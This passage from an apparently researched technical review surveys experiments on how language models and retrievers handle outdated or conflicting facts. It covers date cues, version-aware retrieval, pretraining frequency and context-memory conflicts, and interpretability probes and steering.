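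All seven models moved passages with newer dates up the list. The average year of the top ten rose by 0.8 to 4.8 years, depending on the model and the set of queries, and one passage moved 95 places. These shifts are modest compared with sorting by date alone, which would have made the top ten 90 years newer. The average passage moved 1.8 to 5.3 places, compared with 50 for a complete reversal.

The design could also explain part of the shift. The top ten started with the ten oldest dates, so even random reshuffling would have raised their average year. In a second, more direct test, Fang and colleagues took pairs of passages that human assessors had judged equally relevant, dated the model's preferred passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked again. The models reversed up to 25% of their choices on average. Giving the preferred passage the newer date instead would show how many of these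 reversals came from the added text rather than from the age it suggested.

These experiments suggest that models favour text with newer dates, even when the dates are invented and the passages have not changed. This preference is reasonable when the subject changes over time and the date is genuine. But when a website owner corrects a typo, the "last updated" date resets without the facts becoming any more current.

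*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa et al., 2026) reports a case in which a date makes models choose older text. The researchers gave each model two versions of a Wikipedia page. Each version had a revision date, when it was saved, and a collection date, when someone downloaded it. The collection date doesn't show when the text last changed. The researchers explained both dates in the prompt.

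One question was which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025. The older version, from August 2024, listed the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the newer one, from 8 July 2025, listed the Boston Bruins. Oh and colleagues gave one version a collection date of 16 July and the other 17 July, then swapped the dates. They changed nothing else, so the answer should have been Boston both times.

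Across 595 pages, five open-weight models gave the right answer much less often when the older version of a page had the collection date that matched the question. Accuracy fell from 77.1% to 28.3% for Qwen2.5-72B and from 51.0% to 3.7% for Phi-4, a smaller model from Microsoft. In most of the cases they newly got wrong, the models gave the outdated answer. To rule out other explanations, Oh and colleagues then varied the test.

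| Version of the test | Items | Fall in accuracy across the five models, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Collection on the question date or the day after | 595 | 37.6–51.4 |
| Collection on the question date or the day before | 497 | 29.0–39.6 |
| Instruction not to choose by collection date | 128 | 37.9–50.8 |
| Statement that both texts are archived versions | 128 | 42.2–57.8 |
| Question date written with the month's name | 128 | 31.6–53.1 |
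| Invented facts | 128 | 92.2–95.7 |

The effect remained when the prompt made clear that the texts were archived versions. Without that statement, the models' answers might have been justified, because a live page that still says Columbus on 16 July is some evidence that Harris still plays there. The test with the day before the question rules out a simple preference for the text collected first, because the matching date was now the later of the two. The models were misled by a date on or very near the one in the question. When both collection dates fell months after the question, swapping them changed accuracy by at most 2.7 points.

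The models seem to have found the date closest to the one in the question without checking whether it was the right kind of date. A general preference for newer text could explain Fang and colleagues' results, but not these. Most of the effect remained when the question date was written in a different form, so the models were using the meaning of the dates at least in part. Choosing the closest date often works. When each version's collection date matched the date for which that version was correct, accuracy on questions about the earlier date was 13.5 to 24.8 points higher than with no collection dates.

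More capable models did far better. With GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, recent commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the swap lowered accuracy on Wikipedia pages by 0.4 to 2.3 points, too little to show a real effect. Both models answered every question about invented facts correctly at a high reasoning setting. At the low setting, Claude Fable 5.1 lost 14.1 points, mainly because it gave longer answers. Just one of its 256 answers in the worse condition contained only the outdated value.

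Reasoning seems to be part of the explanation. Switching it on reduced the loss for Qwen3.5-35B from 30.1 to 11.1 points. But Nemotron-3-Nano, which also reasons before it answers, lost 51.8 points. The commercial models cannot run entirely without reasoning, so the test doesn't show whether their resistance comes from reasoning or from differences in size and training.

Many open-weight models, including some from 2026, treat dates as a surface signal, and companies often run such models on their own documents. This finding can't be generalized to all language models, however, because the two commercial models correctly ignored one kind of irrelevant date. The experiments haven't yet shown whether those two also give a genuine date more weight for a fact that can change, such as a person's team, than for a birthplace.

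The simplest precaution for systems that use the weaker models is to leave collection dates out of the input. Oh and colleagues found that showing the real collection date, which was the same for both versions, lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 15.2 points compared with omitting it, although the difference was statistically significant for only three of the five models.

### Choosing a version before the model reads

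A system can also remove the wrong version before passing the text to the model. The simplest rule keeps the latest version dated on or before the date in question. Oh and colleagues applied it to their 595 pages, and accuracy on questions about the earlier date rose by 15.0 to 30.9 points compared with supplying both versions without collection dates. The rule takes almost no compute, but the system has to identify which texts are versions of the same page and which date the question refers to. The rule can also discard a later correction. If a page had the wrong team in 2024 and an editor fixed it in 2025, the rule would supply the wrong team for a question about 2024.

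Huwiler and colleagues built VersionRAG for software documentation. A language model reads the first pages of each document to find its title and version number. The system then groups the versions of each document, puts them in order and records what changed between them, either from a published list of changes or by comparing the texts. When a user asks a question, a language model identifies the version it refers to, and the system searches only that version.

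In Huwiler and colleagues' own test of 100 questions about 34 documents, VersionRAG with DeepSeek-R1 70B answered 90% correctly, compared with 58% for standard RAG and 64% for GraphRAG, which links related concepts but doesn't track versions. With Llama 3 8B, VersionRAG's lead over standard RAG shrank to eight points (55% against 47%), so the method depends on a fairly capable model. Some categories are also very small. VersionRAG scored 60% on changes that no document announces, but that category had only ten questions.

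VersionRAG took 25 minutes to prepare the documents and cost $0.17, compared with more than five hours and $6.67 for GraphRAG. It used 94% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes), with a total of 186,000 against 2,970,000. Huwiler and colleagues give the token saving as 97%, but that is the saving in money. Standard RAG is simpler still because it only splits the text and computes vectors. VersionRAG also needs documents that state their version and questions that make clear which version they are about. Huwiler and colleagues chose software manuals and release notes, which have version numbers, but a shop's refund page usually has none.

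Yadav's MemStrata records when each fact started and stopped being current, called its validity interval, so it doesn't need version numbers. The system turns a sentence into a subject, a relation and a value, such as "session timeout, is, 1,800 seconds". If a later sentence has the same subject and relation but a different value, the system marks the old fact as ended, and searches no longer return it. In Yadav's four tests, this raised accuracy from 20–43% to 95–100%, and the system gave the old value at most 3% of the time. Retrieving a passage took about two seconds, as with standard RAG, while methods that had a language model check the results took 16 to 18 seconds.

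The test sentences suited this method because each contained only one value that could change. MemStrata replaced the old fact in about 97% of these cases, but extraction succeeded only about 44% of the time on less regular sentences. MemStrata also treats the order in which facts arrive as the order in which they became true. If it read the 14-day refund page first and found an old 30-day page a week later, it would retire the correct value. The same would happen with a false statement that arrived late, or with a fact about a second person of the same name if the system didn't tell the two apart.

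Removing text too readily also lowers accuracy. An earlier version of MemStrata, which merged nearly identical sentences, scored 62% on 50 questions about facts that had not changed, compared with 86% for standard RAG. The final version, which keeps every sentence unless a newer one contradicts it, scored 82%.

Özer and Yıldız took a similar approach, but had the answering model do the sorting. For each question, the model extracts dated facts about the subject from the documents, stores them in a table and answers from the matching entries. On the Temporal Wiki questions that the models had got wrong without a document, accuracy was 81% to 83%, compared with 72% to 78% for the best results with retrieved extracts. On Unified Clark, GPT-4o mini improved from 48% to 69%. The method requires an additional pass through the documents, and if the model misses or misdates a fact in that pass, it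 answers from an incomplete or incorrect table.

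## Studies of how often a fact appears in training data

When a system passes both the old and new versions of a fact to a model, the model may already have learned one of them in training, usually the older one, because people had been writing about it before the change. One explanation of stale answers is that, given two contradictory passages, a model tends to answer from the one whose content appeared more often in its training text. The number of times a fact or name appears in that text is called its pretraining frequency.

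A direct test would count how often each of two conflicting statements appears in the training text, give the model both, and check whether it tends to choose the more frequent one. Most developers don't publish their training text, so researchers usually measure popularity, answer confidence or plausibility instead. Popularity, such as the number of views of a Wikipedia page, is a stand-in for frequency. Answer confidence is the probability a model assigns to its own answer before it is given any documents. Plausibility is how believable a claim looks, which a model can judge even if the claim never appeared in its training text.

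These measures can give different results. A retail chain may be very popular although few pages mention its refund period. A model may be confident of a figure that appears on only a few pages, if those pages all give the same figure. A 14-day refund period is plausible even for a shop that no training text mentions. But the former refund period of a famous chain might score highly on every measure, which would make it hard to tell which one explains the model's preference for it.

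### How a learned preference changes the odds

In the refund example, the correctly counted evidence favoured the new period of 14 days by 9 to 1. Suppose the shop belongs to a large chain, and the 30-day figure appeared so often in the model's training data that the model starts with odds of 20 to 1 for 30 days. After it reads the same pages, the odds for 30 days are still 20 to 9, or about 2 to 1. If it also counts the three copies of the old page separately, the odds rise to 320 to 9, or about 36 to 1.

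A starting preference of 20 to 1 is hard to justify for a fact that can change. If the training pages are two years old and one chain in five changes its refund period each year, the chance that the old policy has survived is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Even if that policy was certainly correct when the pages were written, the starting odds in its favor should be no more than 0.64 to 0.36, or about 1.8 to 1, if 14 days is the only alternative. The retrieved pages would then shift the odds to about 5 to 1 for 14 days. More old pages in the training data might well strengthen what the model learned, but they would not raise the limit of 1.8 to 1.

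### Tests with both statements in the context

*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a direct test. The researchers asked eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, questions without any documents, and had each model write a short background text supporting its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a passage supporting a different answer of the same type, such as another person's name. An automatic check removed passages that didn't support their answers. The researchers also dropped questions on which a model changed its answer after reading its own background text, because the model had not firmly learned that answer. Finally, each model read both passages in random order and chose one of the two answers or "uncertain".

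The measure leaves out the "uncertain" replies:

share of learned answers = learned ÷ (learned + other)

A model with no preference would score 50% when it reads one passage for each answer. The table gives scores for five of the models on PopQA, a set of questions about people, films and other entities.

| Model | None for, two against | One for, two against | One for, one against | Two for, one against |
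|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 30.0% | 43.0% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 91.0% |
| PaLM 2 | 15.8% | 15.8% | 56.8% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.0% | 21.6% | 58.4% | 72.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.7% | 29.5% | 45.9% | 74.6% |

Xie and colleagues describe the results as a strong confirmation bias, comparing them with a test in which the models read only opposing text and nearly always gave up the learned answer. But adding a passage that supports the learned answer would make even an unbiased model choose it more often. Compared with an even split, the preference for the learned answer is clear in GPT-4, small on average (54% across the eight models) and absent in ChatGPT and Vicuna-7B. Most models also favored the answer that most of the passages supported, but some of the additional passages came from Wikipedia, so the quality of the evidence may have changed along with its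 quantity.

Xie and colleagues sorted the questions by monthly Wikipedia page views. The preference for the learned answer was stronger for popular entities, and GPT-4 chose it about 80% of the time for the most popular ones. The researchers suggest that the models may have seen these facts more often in training, but they did not count mentions.

At least two other explanations fit the same result. Models answer questions about popular entities more accurately, so the opposing passage about a popular entity is more likely to be false and may look less believable. The wording could also play a part, because each model wrote its own supporting passage, while ChatGPT wrote the opposing one. Only in ChatGPT's own test did both passages come from the same writer, and there it showed no preference for its learned answer. That is a single case, but the test would be worth repeating with passages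 written by a third model.

The order of the passages mattered more than prior learning for some models. Llama 2 7B chose its learned answer 33.3% of the time when the passage supporting it came first and 82.8% when it came last. For PaLM 2, the figures were 38.6% and 72.2%, while GPT-4's barely changed.

### One document against parametric knowledge

A larger group of experiments gives the model a single document that contradicts what it learned. These experiments show how strongly a model favors its learned answer, but not how it chooses between two documents.

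In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) gave each model real documents containing the right answers to questions it had answered wrongly without help. Across six sets of questions, three open-weight models kept their wrong answer in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. Mixtral-8x7B switched to the right answer in 77% of cases on average and gave a new wrong answer in 21%. Models therefore misread the document much more often than they ignored it.

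A model was more likely to keep its learned answer if that answer also appeared in the document. For example, one question asked for the main performer at the Super Bowl 50 halftime show. The model had learned Beyoncé, while the document named Coldplay and mentioned Beyoncé as a guest. Among documents where Llama 2 7B kept its wrong learned answer, 32% to 88% contained that answer, depending on the set of questions, compared with 5% to 28% of all documents.

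Kortukov and colleagues tested whether this was a cause by adding the learned answer to the end of the document after the words "Unrelated text". On one set, this raised the share of cases in which Llama 2 7B kept its wrong answer from 0.4% to 12.0%. Some of the increase may come from the model having one more name to copy, whether or not it had learned that name. The result is still relevant to outdated facts because an announcement of a change often includes the old value, which the model may have learned, as in "Our refund period is now 14 days instead of 30".

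These low failure rates probably don't apply to well-known stale facts. The researchers chose questions that the models got wrong, and many of the wrong answers were probably guesses about obscure subjects. A stale fact was correct when the model learned it and may have appeared thousands of times in its training data.

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, covered both directions. They took 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news, and changed the answer in the accompanying document. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and replaced names with similar, invented or comical ones, so Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

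The six models adopted the document's error in 31% (Claude Opus) to 63% (GPT-3.5) of cases where their own answer had been right. When the document was right and their own answer had been wrong, they followed the document in 79% to 90% of cases and kept their own answer in 4% to 7%. All six therefore leaned towards the document, and they differed mainly in how often they rejected a wrong one.

Wu and colleagues found that confidence and plausibility had separate effects on whether models adopted a document's answer. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the probability a model gave its own answer went with a drop of 1 to 4.5 points in how often it adopted the document's, depending on the subject area. Models also rejected the document's value more often the further it was from the correct one. This tendency gives little protection against outdated values, which are usually close to the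 current ones.

Using confidence to settle conflicts could even make the problem worse. Wu and colleagues had models answer with and without the document, then kept the answer whose words had the higher average probability. Overall accuracy rose for all three models tested, but the models also kept more of their own wrong answers when the document was right. If frequent repetition in training has made a model confident of an old refund period, this rule will tend to keep the old period.

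### Countries, capitals and common names

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, rechecked a 2023 study by Yu and colleagues that had reported a frequency effect. The test uses prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They paired 218 countries with the capitals of other countries to make 47,299 prompts, which they tested on 31 models, from the small GPT-2 to Qwen3-32B.

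Seventeen of the 31 models gave the real capital more often for countries with more common names. In each of these models, the correlation was at least 0.3, and the most common tenth of countries scored at least five points above the least common tenth. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the test, showed no such effect.

Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations for the exceptions. The Qwen3 models may have learned the capitals of even rarely mentioned countries thoroughly, because they trained on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as the older Pythia models. Alternatively, the frequency measure may be inaccurate, since it came from a general index of word use on the web, in Wikipedia and in the news rather than from the models' own training text. The choice of subject may also matter, because even the least famous country gets far more coverage than an obscure film.

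In their original study, Yu and colleagues found that models gave the real capital more often when the false one was a common name, which complicates the claim about frequency. If models simply chose the more frequent name, a well-known city such as London should have misled them more often than an obscure one. A likely reason is that models have learned very firmly that London is the capital of a different country. Their choice may therefore depend on how often a name occurs together with the subject of the question, which a count of the name alone doesn't measure.

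Changing only the wording of the question also altered how often a model gave its learned answer, by up to 95 percentage points. Replacing the bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models more likely to give the false answer. A frequency effect measured with one prompt may therefore be much weaker or stronger with another.

### When the model has already given an answer

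Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested more recent models on 450 PopQA questions, split into three equal groups by their subjects' page views. Subjects in the least popular group had 27 to 373 views a month, and those in the most popular had 2,893 to 492,490. In one condition, the model read a single sentence with a wrong answer, such as the name of another director, followed by the question. In a second condition, the conversation already contained the question and the model's own answer. The user then wrote that a new source disagreed, gave the same false sentence and asked again.

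The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

| Model | Sentence alone, least popular | Sentence alone, most popular | After own answer, least popular | After own answer, most popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
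| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

With the sentence alone, four of the five models accepted almost everything, and popularity hardly mattered. After they had given an answer, popularity made a clear difference for every model except Gemini. Jeripity Venkata summarises this with a logistic regression, which relates the odds of adopting the false answer to page views:

ln(odds) = *a* + β × ln(page views + 1)

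The coefficient β was between −0.38 and −0.50 for the five models. A tenfold increase in page views multiplies the odds by about 10^β, which is 0.42 for the weakest effect and 0.32 for the strongest. (This assumes a natural logarithm, which fits the rates in the table.) For Claude, with a β of −0.39, if the odds are 9 to 1 (90%) for a subject with 1,000 views, they would fall to 3.7 to 1 (79%) at 10,000 views and 1.5 to 1 (60%) at 100,000. Gemini's coefficient is the largest but the least certain, and it is not statistically significant in some of the checks.

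Jeripity Venkata argues that the same sentence succeeded in the first condition but met resistance in the second because a lone sentence doesn't activate the learned answer. A sentence placed directly before a question also looks like material the user wants the model to use. In the second condition, both answers are in the context, as in a conflict between passages, but that alone isn't enough to produce the same resistance. When a single message contained "You said" followed by the model's answer, GPT-5.5 still adopted the false answer for 98.2% of the questions, compared with 84.0% in the full conversation.

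Jeripity Venkata attributes that gap to the structure of the conversation, arguing that an answer in the model's own turn counts as a real commitment. But only his full-conversation prompt warns that a new source disagrees, and that warning alone might make a model more careful. DeepSeek also gave neither answer in about a quarter of the conversations, which accounts for some of its apparent resistance.

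Explicit instructions had a larger effect than popularity. All five models adopted the false answer essentially every time when told to use only the document, but between 6% (GPT-5.5) and 71% (DeepSeek) of the time when told to rely on their own knowledge. Many companies tell their assistants to answer only from the supplied documents, which should reduce the influence of a refund period learned in training. That instruction doesn't specify which of two contradictory documents to use, so a learned preference could still affect which one the model chooses.

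The regression shows an association, and it doesn't control for whether the model's first answer was right. In the single-message test, Llama adopted the false sentence for 83.0% of the questions it had originally answered wrongly and 56.6% of those it had answered correctly. The model may be harder to sway on popular subjects because it is more often right about them. With outdated facts, a popular answer wouldn't necessarily be correct, since a model could have learned it just as thoroughly even though it is no longer true. The paper also overstates the danger of false documents at one point, where it gives GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts as 94.6%. That is the figure for the least popular group in its results.

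### Counting mentions in an open training corpus

All of these studies use page views, general word counts or the model's own answers in place of pretraining frequency. Researchers can count the actual frequency for the OLMo models because their developers published the training text. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) indexed 7.4 trillion tokens of this text, which took 16 large computers a week, and counted the mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products.

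The rankings of entities by mentions and by Wikipedia page views had an average correlation of 0.76, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation was only 0.10 among the rare entities alone and 0.41 among the popular ones. Part of this contrast comes from how Mozafari and colleagues selected the entities. They took the 200 most and 200 least mentioned of each type and left out the middle, which tends to raise the overall correlation, while the narrow range within each group lowers the other two. Page views seem adequate for separating famous subjects from obscure ones, which is how Jeripity Venkata used them, but they are a poor guide to which of two obscure subjects appears more often in a model's training data.

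The researchers then asked two OLMo models which of two entities was more popular. The larger model's ranking correlated at 0.80 with the number of mentions, so training text probably influences which entities a model rates as well known. However, no document contradicted the model in this test, and judging popularity is a different task from choosing between conflicting facts.

The frequency of two names in training data also can't predict by itself whether a model will recognise a fact about them, because the order of the names can matter. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) counted names in an earlier OLMo training corpus and asked OLMo models to confirm relationships that hold in both directions, such as being siblings. OLMo 2 13B confirmed that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego. In general,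 the models recognised a fact more often when the frequent name came first, but the order made no significant difference when both names were frequent.

How common a name is might influence a model's choice even between facts it could not have learned. In Östling and Kurfalı's experiment with invented bands, models usually gave only one of two conflicting names, even when both sentences were in the same language. Language and knowledge of the band cannot explain those choices, but familiarity with parts of the name or its position in the text might.

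### Popular answers in multiple-choice tests

If models simply preferred popular names, a famous wrong answer should attract them even when they are given no document. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tested this by giving each question several sets of wrong options with different numbers of Wikipedia page views. They report that models chose popular but wrong answers 66% of the time in the hardest version, but every wrong option there was more popular than the right one, so any mistake counted as a popular choice. Comparing accuracy on the same questions across the different sets of wrong options is a fairer measure of popularity's effect.

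| Model | Random wrong options | More popular than the right one | Less popular than the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

Popular wrong options did not lower the accuracy of the four small models. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a famous name unrelated to the question may be easy to rule out. When one wrong option was very popular and two were moderately popular, these models scored 3 to 6 points lower than with random options. The two commercial models lost 6 to 7 points when all the wrong options were more popular. The effect of popularity in this test is therefore modest and depends on how well the popular name fits the question. An outdated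 answer fits very well because it was once correct.

### Search models that favour an expected answer

Parametric knowledge can also influence which documents reach the model. Retrievers, the networks that turn questions and passages into vectors, are usually built from language models and retain some of their knowledge. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested whether eight retrievers score passages higher when they contain an answer the retrievers already associate with the question.

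For a question about the citizenship of the Indian politician Mukul Roy, the two passages were "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" and "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria". Both match the question equally well, so a retriever that looked only for statements about his citizenship would prefer each about half the time. The researchers measured the expectation as the difference between two log probabilities:

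expectation = ln P(India | question) − ln P(Bulgaria | question)

They kept only cases in which this figure was positive. DPR, a retriever from 2020, gave the expected answer the higher score in 62.5% of these cases, and the recent Qwen3-Embedding-8B did so in 94.6%. For every retriever, the expected answer's advantage in search score tended to be larger when the expectation was stronger, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.52.

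In a harder test, the expected answer appeared in a sentence that didn't answer the question, such as "Mukul Roy died in India" for a question about citizenship. Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked this kind of sentence above the one about citizenship in 65.0% of cases, and DPR did so in 36.6%.

Favouring India over Bulgaria is harmless here because India is correct. But Avigad and colleagues also found the preference in questions with several correct answers, where a retriever ranked passages with a familiar answer above passages with equally valid but less familiar ones. They argue, but did not test, that this preference could bring up stale answers when facts change. If the retriever has learned the chain's 30-day refund period, its preference could decide the order of two pages that otherwise score almost the same. A system that passes on only a few passages might then pass on only copies of the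 old page, so even an answering model with no preference of its own would not receive the new one.

### Whether older facts gain from their age

People often infer from the claim about frequency that models favour older facts, because these have had longer to accumulate mentions. Suppose new pages stating a chain's refund period appear at a steady rate of 1,000 a year. The chain offered 30 days for eight years, then switched to 14 days six months before the end of a model's training text. The text would then contain 8,000 mentions of 30 days and 500 of 14 days, a ratio of 16 to 1.

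In reality, a change attracts extra coverage. If coverage in the first six months were ten times the usual rate, the new fact would have 5,000 mentions, and the ratio of old mentions to new would shrink to 1.6 to 1. Removing duplicate pages from the training text would reduce the old fact's lead further if many of its mentions were copies. Old pages that stay online, and new pages that repeat them, would increase it. A fact's age therefore doesn't reliably predict its share of the mentions.

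If a fact changed after the training text ended, the model doesn't know the new value because the text has practically no mentions of it, however long the old value had been true. A long-standing value may still be harder to correct because the model learned it more firmly.

The experiments on popularity can't settle the question, because most of their facts don't change. PopQA consists mainly of stable details such as a film's director or genre, and Fouilhé and colleagues focused on capitals. Jeripity Venkata counted the edits to each subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and found that the count was unrelated to page views and did not help predict a model's answers. But he counted edits to the whole entry, not just to the fact in question, so this is weak evidence about facts that changed. He also notes that in DynamicQA, which includes changing facts, popularity predicted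 resistance to a document less well than changeability did (the correlations were 0.10 and 0.27 in absolute value).

It is therefore a reasonable hypothesis that models favor old refund periods, office-holders and library calls because these have accumulated more mentions in training data, but these studies don't establish it. Researchers could test it with OLMo's published training text. They could take facts that changed before the text ends, count the sentences that state each value, and give the model one undated passage for each. They could then compare old facts that had similar numbers of mentions but had been true for different lengths of time. If the counts predicted the model's choices and the length of time didn't improve the prediction, accumulation would be a good explanation. If the model still chose the older facts when the counts were equal, something else about those facts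 would have to explain it.

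## Experiments inside the model

The experiments so far compare the text a model receives with the answer it gives. When the answer is outdated, these comparisons can't show whether the model failed to register the newer value or registered it and still produced the older one. Researchers with access to the numbers a model computes as it reads can investigate this.

### Probes, steering and training from scratch

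A language model processes its input in layers. In each layer, every token has an activation, a list of numbers that the next layer builds on. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from these activations, such as which refund period is current. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it when it answers.

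Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, usually by adding the same vector each time. If the answer changes, the researchers have shown that they can control it at that point, but the original error may have arisen elsewhere. Researchers can also delete parts of a model, as in the work on sycophancy covered in the next section.

Researchers can also train small models from scratch on an artificial language. In ordinary training text, the newest value of a fact may also tend to be the rarest or the last one mentioned, and it is hard to measure how often. In an artificial language, the experimenter chooses how often these cues coincide and can train the same model several times.

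### Old answers from models that still hold the new value

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied an error they call stale binding, in which a model returns an earlier value of the right variable. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B read lists that reassigned a variable several times, and 331 of its 333 errors were old values of that variable. The main test used 1,200 dialogues in which a user revises preferences for meals, music and learning styles, then asks for one of the current preferences. Qwen gave the current preference in 471 dialogues and an old one in 589.

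The researchers trained a probe to identify the current value, out of 21 possible values, from the activations in the last layer. In the dialogues where the models gave an old value, the probe assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in Llama 3.1 8B, about 7 points lower than when the models answered correctly. Probes trained on shuffled labels assigned it only 3% to 6%. Both models' activations therefore still contained information about the current value when the models gave an old one.

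Guo and colleagues looked for the cause in attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens. For each token, an attention head scores the earlier tokens and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Tokens with a larger weight contribute more to the result. The researchers call it attention drift when old values receive priority over the current one, and measure it as a share:

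old-value share = attention to old values ÷ (attention to old values + attention to the current value)

In Qwen, this share was 19.4 percentage points higher for old answers than for correct ones, after adjusting for dialogue length. In Llama, the difference was only 1.2 points and could have been due to chance. When the researchers compared dialogues with and without a conflicting update, they found a shift towards old values in five models, but the shift also occurred when the answers were correct. Attention drift alone therefore doesn't explain every stale answer.

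A simplified one-layer model shows how an outdated value could become the more likely answer. It assumes that the probability of each answer equals the share of attention its statements receive. Suppose three old pages give a refund period of 30 days, and a newer page that gives 14 days gets twice as much attention as each of them. The old pages together get 60% of the attention, so the probability of answering 30 days is 60%. This explanation would also fit the repetition effects described earlier, but Guo and colleagues did not test it on retrieved pages.

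The argument is weaker when the old values all differ. If the three old pages gave 20, 30 and 60 days, 14 days would have a probability of 40% and each of the others 20%. A model set to output its most likely answer, as in most of these experiments, would still be right. It would be wrong only if a single old value outweighed the new one. The researchers measured this in one attention head of Pythia-160M, a very small model. When the model gave an old answer, the strongest old value had an average advantage of 1.3 to 1 over the new one.

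The researchers got stronger evidence by replacing parts of the computation. For each of 120 lists that Qwen got wrong, they renamed the variable in the earlier lines so that the old values no longer competed, which produced a matching list that Qwen got right. They then copied activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying activations from late layers closed 78.1% of the gap between the two runs in how strongly the model favoured the current value, while copying those from early and middle layers had no effect. Copying only the keys of the old values, the vectors that determine their attention scores, closed 49.2% of the gap.

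The researchers also tried to correct the errors by changing attention directly. A program found the current and old values in each dialogue, then raised the attention scores of the current value and lowered those of the old ones. For comparison, they added the current value to the dialogue as a written reminder. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Unchanged | Attention changed | Written reminder |
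|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.5% | 95.2% | 99.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.7% | 93.1% | 68.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7% | 88.6% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4% | 81.4% | 98.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.1% | 91.9% | 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 68.9% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.5% | 41.7% | 98.5% |

For the first five models, the program adjusted the strength of the change for each dialogue. It applied a fixed change to the last two, which may be why they improved less. At least 98% of the already correct answers stayed correct. The method has limited practical use, however, because the program has to find the right value first and could print it instead. The written reminder also worked better for four of the seven models and doesn't require access to their internals.

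The wording of the dialogues probably exaggerates the problem. In half of them, the user later compares options and says "I am still thinking about" the old value, which a person might take as a change of mind. These dialogues account for 507 of the 589 times Qwen answered with the old value. When the researchers replaced the sentence with one stating that the old value was no longer current, Qwen's rate of such answers in this half fell from 84.8% to 25.5%, and GPT-4o's fell from 19.0% to zero.

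The probe and attention measurements were not repeated with the clearer wording. Most of Qwen's correct answers came from dialogues without the ambiguous sentence, so the 19.4-point gap in attention may partly reflect the extra mention of the old value. The error doesn't depend on the ambiguity, because moving a clearly outdated mention closer to the question raised how often Qwen gave the old value from 14.8% to 36.7%.

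### Detecting a conflict without resolving it

Yang and colleagues tested whether a model's activations reveal contradictions between passages. They gave Llama 3.1 8B conflicting and consistent versions of the same material and trained a probe on each layer. For most kinds of conflict, the probes in the middle and later layers separated the two versions with an AUROC above 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. Probes detected conflicts over dates and shared names in earlier layers than conflicts involving misinformation and faulty reasoning. The pattern was similar in GPT-OSS-20B.

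Llama's activations distinguished conflicting from consistent text, yet it answered only 19.5% of the questions about conflicts over time correctly. Yang and colleagues describe the signal as awareness of the conflict. That may be too strong, because they also suggest that the early detection relies on explicit markers in the text, and a probe can pick up such markers even if the model has not compared the two claims.

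They then measured how much each passage contributed to the model's answer. They added the passage to every combination of the other passages and used a separate small model to measure how much more likely the answer became each time. A passage's contribution is the average of these changes. When Llama summarised passages about different people or things with the same name, the first passage accounted for 69.0% of the total, about twice an equal share. It accounted for 38.4% when the passages differed in level of detail (an equal share would be roughly 19%) and 35.0% when they differed in perspective (roughly 22%).

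The researchers report that the first passage dominated the summaries written by all seven models they tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Every passage belonged in those summaries, so the results don't show how often models choose the first passage when only one value is current. Order effects also vary between models and tasks. In the experiments on popular facts, Llama 2 7B favoured the last passage.

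To reduce the effect of passage order, the researchers recorded the model's activations for each passage separately and averaged them. They then steered the activations for the combined text towards this average. Llama's accuracy rose from 19.5% to 38.7% on conflicts over time, and from 27.5% to 35.4% on misinformation. GPT-OSS-20B improved by only 0.9 points on conflicts over time, to 64.1%, but by 10 points on faulty reasoning. However, on questions about time, the share of Llama's claims that the passages supported fell from 53.7% to 49.0%.

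Llama's improvement may have little to do with order. A different steering vector, which strengthens the influence of the context in general, produced about four fifths of that gain, raising Llama's accuracy on conflicts over time to 34.7%.

### Steering between a document and parametric knowledge

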